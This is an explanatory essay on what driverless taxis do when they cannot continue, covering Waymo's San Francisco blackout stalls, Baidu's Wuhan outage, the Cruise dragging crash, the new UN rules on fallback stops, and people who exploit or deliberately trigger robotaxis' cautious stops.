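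Waymo's cars were meant to treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person in a remote center to confirm that it can go, and it stays where it is until someone answers. The answers came late that evening, so the cars that had sent requests stayed stopped for longer.

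Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to California's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for about five hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose far above normal. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo stopped offering rides and began to park its cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

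Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. SFCTA, the county's transportation agency, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is roughly the number of stops, not cars. The filing's count also includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed at least three-quarters of those signals without a long stop.

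### Why the answers came late

A Waymo car that was unsure about an intersection needed help from one of a limited number of people, whereas a pilot who loses the radio can follow the rule for radio failure alone, and a drone can fly its lost-link route alone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of these people on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer questions from the cars, which can accept or reject the advice. They don't watch or steer the cars.

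Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars as long as the cars run into problems at different times. The blackout caused the same problem for many cars at once, so the need for their help rose across the whole fleet.

Suppose that a team of ten answers requests and that each request takes a minute on average, so the team can handle ten a minute. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard formula for such a queue gives these waits:

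| Requests per minute | Average wait before someone responds |
|---|---|
| 8 | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 99 seconds |
| 12 | Grows by 12 seconds every minute |

Between the first row and the third, requests rise by less than a fifth and the wait becomes eight times as long. Above ten a minute there is no longer a stable average. If λ requests arrive each minute and the team answers μ of them, then after t minutes

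backlog = (λ − μ) × t

wait = backlog ÷ μ

If 12 requests arrive each minute and the team answers 10, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the next car to request help will wait 12 minutes. If requests then drop back to eight a minute, the queue shrinks by only two a minute, and the team needs another hour to clear it.

A real backlog would grow somewhat more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. But stopped cars hold up traffic, and the congestion can make other cars stop and request help. A similar feedback loop caused congestion collapses on the internet. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern fits Waymo's timeline of hours without apparent trouble, followed by serious delays within an hour.

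Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks also failed during the blackout, and people at robotics and self-driving companies speculated that this had cut some cars off from the staff who could help them. Waymo blames the backlog. If the network failures contributed, hiring more staff would have solved only part of the problem.

Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo suspended it about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. In the example above, 20 cars are waiting after ten minutes and 110 after 55.

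### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark signals, so they send fewer requests. In the example, halving the requests from 12 a minute to six would let the same ten people answer almost at once. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

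Fewer checks also mean that the cars cross more intersections without confirmation from staff, which was meant to keep a car from going when it shouldn't. This tradeoff seems reasonable because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals successfully, though it depends on how often staff used to tell a car to wait. Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it could not say how many people it had added.

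On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Several had to be towed because their batteries had died, and some drivers behind the cars waited more than three hours, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Neither the alert nor the marking would have helped much, because a car with a flat battery can't move even if someone responds immediately. Waiting in traffic is a safe fallback only while the charge lasts, and a crowd that traps many cars for hours can drain all their batteries on the same evening.

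### What people in San Francisco could tell

A driver who came up behind one of the stopped cars in December could tell from its hazard lights that something was wrong, but not whether the car would move again. Most did, and a car might start just as another driver was pulling around it. At a four-way stop, drivers go in turn, so when a car doesn't take its turn, the others have to guess whether it is yielding or stuck.

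Waymo had a hotline for police, firefighters and other first responders. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A state law set a 30-second limit on such waits, starting in July 2026. The hotline was backed up when the city most needed to know which cars would move. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned one of Waymo's chief executives to ask the company to remove the cars.

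A deputy fire chief told the hearing covered in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that even when firefighters reach Waymo's remote staff, the staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, and firefighters have to do it themselves. Only one US-based team at Waymo could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). During the blackout, first responders moved two cars by hand, and Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved about 60. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

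Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a law school center that studies technology, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

Passengers were better informed, at least in principle. Waymo tells riders to stay belted in if a car can't continue, but lets them get out if they choose. Its support staff contact riders when the software detects an interrupted trip.

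The public waited longer for information. In early January, Waymo claimed its figures on the stops were confidential, and it released them only at the end of the month. At the March hearing, it still wouldn't say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Shortly before 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began reporting to police that driverless taxis had stopped in the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some were in fast lanes or on elevated roads. WIRED's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways* describes a dashcam recording in which a driver passes 16 of them in 90 minutes and nearly hits one several times.

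The police reported no injuries, but WIRED found evidence of at least three collisions. In one, a man driving at more than 40 miles per hour hit a stopped robotaxi after the car in front of him swerved around it. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) describes what seems to be the same crash and reports that the authorities ruled that the two sides shared liability.

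The robotaxi he hit may well have been signaling. Witnesses and passengers told TechNode (2026) that the stopped cars' hazard lights were flashing, and Carscoops describes videos of several cars with their lights on, though neither account establishes that every car signaled. But a light helps only if a driver can see it in time. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers 18 metres a second. If the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 27 metres before braking and 23 while braking, or 50 in all. If the vehicle in front hides the robotaxi until it is 40 metres away, even a driver who understands the signal can't stop in time.

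Passengers knew little more than the drivers around them. A student told WIRED that her car stopped four or five times before it came to a final stop at an intersection. A message on the screen instructed her and her two friends to keep their seatbelts on and wait for a company representative, who would arrive in five minutes. It took about half an hour to reach customer service by phone, and after another hour without help they got out and went home.

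A passenger surnamed Lu was stuck on an elevated ring road with trucks passing on both sides. His app still showed the trip as active, and a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue" only after about 30 minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. In a video Lu gave to City News Service for *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, his calls from the back seat disconnect on their own.

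The emergency button worked for only some passengers. One woman's screen showed that it was unavailable. Another passenger waited ten minutes for the promised staff, then pressed the button and got an answer within seconds. The agent told him to leave the car. The doors opened, but on a fast road getting out could be more dangerous than staying in.

The promise of help in five minutes gave passengers a reason to stay in a car that might be hit from behind, and in that respect it was worse than no message. Other drivers had no estimate, and they couldn't tell from a stopped car's flashing lights how long it would be there. In San Francisco, the lights on a stopped Waymo car usually meant a delay of some minutes, whereas in Wuhan they could mean that the car would stay there until somebody came to get it.

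### The cause and the permit freeze

A hundred cars are very unlikely to break down independently on the same evening, so something they shared had probably failed. The police reported only a system malfunction. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the service's later return, attributed the stoppage to a failure of the cloud system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the fault was more likely in the link between the cars and the company's servers than in the driving software. Robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance for a whole fleet on shared central systems (Tech Brew, 2026).

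If Zhu is right, the trigger was much like a drone's lost link. A failed link would also explain why help was so hard to get, since it can both stop the cars and cut them off from the people meant to rescue them. Some of the difficulty may just have come from many passengers calling customer service at once.

Wuhan's transport bureau promised in early April to publish the results of its investigation. By September, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

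Baidu's outage also affected competitors that didn't use its system. In April, officials from three agencies, including the industry ministry, met representatives of the cities with robotaxi or autonomous-driving pilots and told local governments to carry out reviews, and China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) attributes this account to people familiar with the matter. The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new pilot projects or expanding to more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*.

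San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began authorizing robotaxis again in July. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts around the start of August, mostly on quieter suburban roads. On 18 August it updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept when they order a ride. The update gives passengers notice of possible triggers but gives nearby drivers no information about what the car will do when one occurs.

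### Whether stopping was the safer choice

Both companies' cars stopped, which is usually sensible when a car can't reliably identify what is around it. Driving on can do great harm, and a stationary car can't run anyone over. Industry insiders in China defended the Wuhan stops on these grounds, as a deliberate safety response to an unexpected condition. Spencer Penn, a former Waymo product manager, said much the same about San Francisco. Nobody is known to have been injured because of a stopped car in either event, although the delayed ambulance and the collisions show how easily someone could have been.

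Whether stopping is the better choice depends on how long the stop lasts. Suppose a crash is as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay for one driver, and going ahead while unsure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash. The expected harm of going ahead then equals 100 minutes of delay. If ten drivers behind the car wait one minute for the remote staff to answer, stopping causes 10 minutes of delay in total and is clearly better. If 30 drivers wait the 12 minutes from the queue example, stopping causes 360 minutes of delay, and going ahead would have been better. The car's view of the intersection is the same in both cases. Only the company can see how long its queue is, so it has to pass that information on to the cars or change their instructions.

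A car that stops at a city intersection mainly delays other people, but on an expressway it can cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. Zhu argued that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. Some evidence suggests that they could still move. Lu's car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, and Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that another passenger told Bloomberg the police had someone drive his car to a safe place. This doesn't prove that the cars could have crossed two lanes of traffic on their own with the link down. If they couldn't, stopping in the lane may have been their best remaining option, and the mistake was to send so many cars onto fast roads without a better fallback.

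## What road rules require of a driverless car that cannot continue

Pulling over, which Zhu thought the cars in Wuhan should have done, can also be dangerous. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

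Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they wouldn't block the road. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the car had detected an impact but wrongly classified it as a side impact, for which pulling over was the standard response. The car had also lost track of where the woman was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

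A bystander who knew Cruise's rule might still have guessed wrong about what the car would do, because anyone on the pavement could see a person under the car and would probably have assumed that the car had detected her too. To predict a fallback, people need to know both what the machine has detected and what it is programmed to do in response.

That November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after more kinds of collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car moved again. Cruise disputed this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had asked to review its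 conduct, found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

### Where to stop

A driverless car that can't finish its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car may need to stop this way if, for example, it breaks down mechanically, its driving system fails, or a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It may also need to if it leaves its *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions its maker designed it for. The January version of the entry described a state that minimised the likelihood of a collision, but by June the definition required only a reduction in risk. The UN rules of 2026 use the more modest name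 *mitigated risk condition*.

A stopped car is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adopts a distinction between a minimal risk condition and a *safe state*, because the risk to a stopped car may still be higher than people will accept. The cars that stopped in Wuhan's fast lanes are an example.

The car can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder, or drive on to somewhere safer. The best choice depends on how dangerous it is for the car to keep moving. Suppose that help will take 30 minutes to arrive. Each minute in the lane carries a crash risk of 10 in 10,000, each minute on the shoulder 1 in 10,000, and time in a car park practically none. The car can reach the shoulder in 300 metres and the car park in 2 kilometres. Let m be the risk, again in 10,000, for each 100 metres that the faulty car drives. The total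 risks are roughly:

lane = 10 × 30 = 300

shoulder = 3m + 1 × 30

car park = 20m

| Fault | m | Lane | Shoulder | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several cameras has failed | 1 | 300 | 33 | **20** |
| The car has a poor view to one side | 5 | 300 | **45** | 100 |
| The car is almost blind | 100 | **300** | 330 | 2,000 |

Each fault has a different best answer, shown in bold. The calculation also depends on the car's estimate of m. The Cruise car acted as if moving were nearly harmless when a person was underneath it.

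Traffic can prevent a car with a failed system from taking the better options. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, gives the example of heavy, slow-moving traffic, where the car may be unable to leave its lane.

Even if a manufacturer published the whole calculation, the driver behind would not know whether the car was almost blind or had lost one camera. Two aircraft using TCAS are in a similar position, since only the procedure for choosing a direction is public. Requiring every car to stop in its lane would make its behavior easier to predict, but in the case in the first row of the table, stopping would be fifteen times as risky as driving on to the car park. An ordinary turn signal would let the driver behind know that the car is heading for the shoulder, with much less added risk.

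### What the UN rules settle

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. It adopted two because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a treaty whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under another treaty, which includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

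No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft that will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. If adopted, it would take effect at once, except in countries that had objected or chosen to delay applying it. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

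The GTR has no direct effect on manufacturers. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and to give written reasons if it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until the end of July 2027. Possible topics include behavior after a crash and dealings with emergency responders.

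The GTR's basic standard is that an automated car must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes this from the early 2026 draft and objects that nobody can yet measure it. The draft was more specific about what a car must do after a collision, including "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer.

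This requirement would have kept the Cruise car where it was. It is also easier for a car's perception system to follow than Cruise's rule, because the car only has to detect that a collision has happened, not which side the impact came from. The Alliance complained that the requirement seems to assume that a road safety agent will arrive quickly, which isn't true in much of the United States. A car that waits on a railway crossing for an officer could cause a second, worse collision. Proposed guidance would make an exception for driverless cars that need to move before anyone can verify that their systems still work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An officer might drive such a car by hand.

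For other kinds of failure, the rules specify when a car must fall back but not how. Under further proposed guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could do this, for example, by stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, or driving to the nearest parking spot.

In April 2026, experts in the drafting group recommended leaving the explanation out because the group had not fully explored how the fallback should differ between cars that have a person ready to take over and cars that don't, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SAE, an engineering standards body, argued that after leaving the operational design domain, both kinds of car must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. The rules are also unclear about how a fallback ends. In September, the UK's list of open questions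 included how to define a mitigated risk condition and what obligations apply once a car has reached one.

Cars must also avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic. The UK's proposed guidance on this, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), covers ordinary driving. Under it, a car may join a highway from a ramp, slow down for a traffic light or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though others have to adjust their speed. These examples don't help much in judging a car that stands at a dark traffic signal for many minutes because nobody has answered its request. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UK has since suggested possible new requirements for what a car should do when the remote support it expects doesn't come. Such requirements would address the main failure in San Francisco's blackout.

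### How much to leave to the manufacturer

The UN rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its *safety case* and monitoring of its cars on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative explained this to the UN forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the car is free of unreasonable risk. Under this approach, two manufacturers could choose different fallbacks for the same fault and both comply.

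The Alliance wants regulators to define the safety objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also supports rules about what a car must achieve rather than how it must be designed. The different answers in the table above are a good argument for this view, because a regulator who required every car to stop in the same kind of place would be wrong about some faults and would have to rewrite the rule as the cars improved.

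Objections to leaving so much to manufacturers are mostly about who checks their work. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also wants crash reports to state whether the car had begun a fallback and whether it had remote help. The Alliance argued that internal reviewers should be acceptable if they are separate enough from the people whose work they review. It also fears that detailed reviews would expose trade secrets and that the documents would be used as evidence in lawsuits.

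Even a thoroughly reviewed safety case doesn't help the driver behind the car, who will never read it. AAMVA has suggested publishing summaries of safety cases, with protection for confidential business information. A summary could state where the car stops when it has a choice of places, and how long it waits for remote help before trying something else. Anyone who follows the car for long enough can observe both, and neither reveals much about the software. The Alliance's worry about trade secrets may justify keeping test data and design choices private, but it is a weak reason to withhold what the car does when it cannot continue.

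Regulators may not learn much about badly chosen stopping places either. Manufacturers will have to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. They won't have to report that a car reached one in an unsafe place or conflicted with other traffic on the way, as SAE pointed out in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. Guidance revised in July 2026 refers to whether the car reached a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes, so stopping in a fast lane, as some cars did in Wuhan, might not count as a failure if the safety case allowed it. The drafters postponed the question of what to do when the stopping place itself may have contributed to a collision.

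More detailed rules are possible. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft international standard, ISO 23793-2, sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the whole manoeuvre of stopping on the shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that China's representative told the UN working party that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

Standardising how cars perform each manoeuvre seems more promising than standardising which one they use. If every car that pulls over signals first, slows at a similar rate and stops completely clear of the lane, other drivers can learn to recognise the manoeuvre after seeing it a few times. The manufacturer can still decide which faults trigger it.

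### What other drivers can see

The proposed guidance makes hazard lights optional for a stopped car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an older proposal for UN rules on automated steering would have had them switch on automatically when a driver failed to take over and the car began its fallback. Leaving them optional seems like a mistake, because every car already has them, and without them on, a car that cannot continue looks the same from behind as one waiting in a queue. Hazard lights are ambiguous, since people also use them when double-parked or when traffic ahead slows suddenly, but all of these uses warn others not to expect the car to move normally.

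A newer idea is a *marker lamp*, which shows that a car is driving itself. SAE's standard J3134 specifies turquoise for these lamps. In October 2026, a UN task force presented a first draft of a regulation for them, GlobalAutoRegs reports. A car with marker lamps would need them at the front and rear. They would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. Japan wants the light to be steady and to go out on one side while the turn signal there flashes, presumably to keep the signal easy to see.

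Turquoise is an arbitrary color for an automated car's lamps, just as two red lights are an arbitrary signal for a disabled ship. The European Commission and the Netherlands still had reservations about the color and suggested consulting the UN body that deals with traffic rules. Agreement on whether to use the lamps may matter more than agreement on their color. If every automated car must show them, a car without them probably has a human driver, but in a country that doesn't use them, other drivers can't learn anything from their absence.

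The lamp also shows who is driving rather than whether anything is wrong. It is meant to switch off when the automated system is no longer driving, and the UK has not settled when the system should deactivate after reaching a mitigated risk condition. If the system deactivates as soon as the car stops, the lamp would no longer show other drivers that the stranded car may have nobody inside who can move it. AAMVA suggested considering a worldwide signal that would show whether the system is engaged and whether it is within its approved operating conditions. This would be closer to the ship's lights, since it could change when the car got into trouble.

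In surveys that Japan presented to the UN lighting group, about 70% of respondents in Japan, the UK, the United States and Germany supported a visible distinction between automated and manual driving. That support doesn't establish whether people would drive differently around a car with the signal. Some drivers might leave more room behind a car with turquoise lamps, while others might cut in front of it because they expect it to brake. To find out whether the lamps help when a car fails, researchers would have to compare how drivers approach stopped cars with and without the lamps, including how early they brake or change lanes.

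### What emergency responders can learn and order

California gives police officers and firefighters more information than other road users get. To get a permit for driverless cars, a company must have a plan to give to responders in the areas where its cars operate. The plan explains how to reach the remote staff, tell whether a car is driving itself and remove it from the road. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, requires each car to have a two-way voice link to the company's remote staff. The law also lets responders order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

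The order to leave an area works like a published fallback for a whole fleet, with a clear trigger and a deadline. In San Francisco's blackout, it would probably have helped by keeping more cars from driving into the affected streets. It would have helped less with the cars already waiting there for an answer from remote staff, because they were unable to drive away.

The UN guidance is looser. A car must have some strategy for detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and other road safety agents, who may use lights, sirens, speech or written signs. The manufacturer can rely on remote staff for this, or let the officer drive the car. Its examples of instructions include pulling over, avoiding a particular road and not overtaking.

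A Waymo car failed to follow this last kind of instruction before California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Highway patrol officers sometimes hold traffic back from a hazard by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the car came up behind one of these rolling roadblocks and tried to drive past, but the officer held it back. Regulators also cited the cars' behavior around closed lanes and construction zones.

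Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide on 18 November. Two days later it recalled its cars for a software update that covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. While the suspension lasts, Waymo's cars stay off the roads where stopping in the lane is most dangerous, which makes it easier for the company to choose a fallback.

At the roadblock, the car apparently didn't recognise that it should not continue, so a better stopping place would not have helped. Hogan was also confused by the first rolling roadblock he met, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, as he expects any other driver would. Waymo could program its cars to hold back whenever a police car with flashing lights is doing something the software can't interpret. This would cause some needless delays, but the cars would do what the drivers around them were already doing.

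## People who take advantage of cautious driverless cars

A driverless car that holds back whenever its software is unsure will also hold back for people who have learned to count on its caution. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing without a signal, a pedestrian and a driver both want to go first and both want to avoid a collision. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

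Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 100. If the car yields with probability p, stepping out is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 100 = 101p − 100

This is above zero only if p exceeds 100/101, or about 99%.

| How often the car yields | Value of stepping out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −19.2 | Wait |
| 99% | −0.01 | Wait |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | Cross |
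| 100% | 1 | Cross |

Even if drivers yielded 99% of the time instead of 80%, pedestrians would still do better to wait. If drivers always yielded, pedestrians would do better to cross without waiting. Careful drivers get through town faster partly because pedestrians can't tell them from careless ones, an advantage that a car everyone knows will stop doesn't have.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier summary of the argument, Millard-Ball (2016) predicted that pedestrians would cross "with impunity" wherever cars have room to brake. For a passenger, the ride would be like "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", a line that UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes. Millard-Ball also saw a possible benefit, since this could make city centers better places to walk. Someone who relies on a car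 to stop at a marked crosswalk is only using a right the law already grants.

### People who trigger the stop on purpose

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car wants to cross the road, and the car can drive on a few seconds later, but other people want to keep it stopped.

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that opposes the dominance of cars, posted a video encouraging people to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis (Fortune, 2023). A cone made the car shut down with its hazard lights on until someone removed it or a technician reset the system, according to a news report quoted in World Culture Pictorial's *The Self-Driving Cars Wearing a Cone of Shame*. A Mission Local (2023) reporter followed four members on bicycles as they targeted three cars in one night. The group wanted to influence a state decision on whether Waymo and Cruise could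 carry paying passengers at all hours. Regulators approved the expansion anyway, by three votes to one, and neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone could disable its cars.

People can also stop a robotaxi by standing next to it. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). Waymo's support staff told the passengers they would not direct the car to drive away while someone stood nearby. The attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the rider open up. Waymo, whose cars made 15 million trips in 2025, called the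 January attack rare.

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco, and they all ordered a Waymo at the same moment. Nobody got in, and Waymo charged each of them $5, according to SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025). Waymo shut down its service in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) and did not resume rides there until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street* (Hong, 2026). The local outage cost the group about $250. Walz compared the mass order to a denial-of-service attack on a website, and it also resembles the attacks that exploit TCP's published minimum wait.

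Some people use these triggers for milder reasons. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident who put out a cone and a sign to keep Waymos off a dead-end street after complaints apparently went unanswered. The sign asked human drivers to put the cone back after driving in.

The crossing game doesn't describe the attackers, because they gain from the stop itself and have no reason to end it. A taxi driver might have driven away from the man in San Francisco, which would have given the man less control over how long the encounter lasted. The Waymo's fallback was to stay stopped until he moved, so he decided when it could leave, even though he meant harm. Waymo can't simply remove this behavior, because stopping for people nearby also protects everyone else on the street.

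### Whether people behave differently around driverless cars

The best field evidence is about drivers. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched about 26,000 short recordings from Waymo's cars for cut-ins, where a human driver changed lanes in front of another vehicle. They compared cut-ins in front of the Waymo with those in front of nearby human-driven cars.

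| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68% | 52% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9% | 14% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 52 km/h | 38 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The drivers left about two metres less space when they cut in front of a Waymo than when they cut in front of other cars. The effect was small, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but it remained when the researchers compared only cars moving at similar speeds. The closest cut-ins, though, were rarer in front of a Waymo, which doesn't suggest that the drivers were reckless.

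Alhuraish and his coauthors interpret the larger speed difference as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. The difference also makes the short gaps less dangerous, because the faster car in front pulls away. At the median speeds, the gap grows by 1.9 metres per second in front of a Waymo and by 1.1 in front of a human-driven car, so the two gaps would be equal after a little over two seconds.

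There are other explanations for the difference too. Waymo's cars leave more space in front, which may make it easier to merge close to one. Waymo also published this dataset in 2021, before driverless taxis were common in San Francisco, so many of these drivers had had little chance to learn how a Waymo behaves. If they did rely on the Waymo to brake, they may have judged the risk correctly. In that case, much of the burden fell on the Waymo's passengers, whose car slowed by 2.4 km/h in the next two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars.

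Studies disagree about whether pedestrians take more risks around driverless cars. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on automated trucks, summarises two of them. In a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people in Versailles, participants started crossing later and took longer to cross when the car was driverless. In an Australian survey of 493 people, respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of driverless cars than in front of human drivers. The results may differ because people are bolder when answering a questionnaire than when facing an oncoming car, even a simulated one.

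The Versailles experiment also revealed a danger that the crossing game leaves out. When a driverless car gave way in the near lane, participants tended to accept shorter gaps in front of the ordinary cars in the far lane, so a pedestrian who correctly expects the driverless car to stop can still walk into the path of another car.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, used a real vehicle, limited to 0.2 metres per second for safety. They asked 27 people to cross its path 20 times each, taking small steps to match its low speed. The vehicle chose at random between slowing down and keeping its speed, with odds calculated from a version of the game of chicken. At 572 recorded moments, the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide, and the pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of them.

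The walkers' choices best fitted a model in which a collision is no worse than losing three seconds. That would be implausible for a normal car, but this one moved slowly and carried a passenger who could stop it. The passenger had to stop it three times, and each time the pedestrian later admitted to testing the emergency stop on purpose. All three said they would have been less aggressive without it. Soni and Fox didn't test a human-driven vehicle for comparison, so their experiment can't establish that people treat driverless ones differently, but it suggests that some people act more aggressively when they know something will stop the vehicle.

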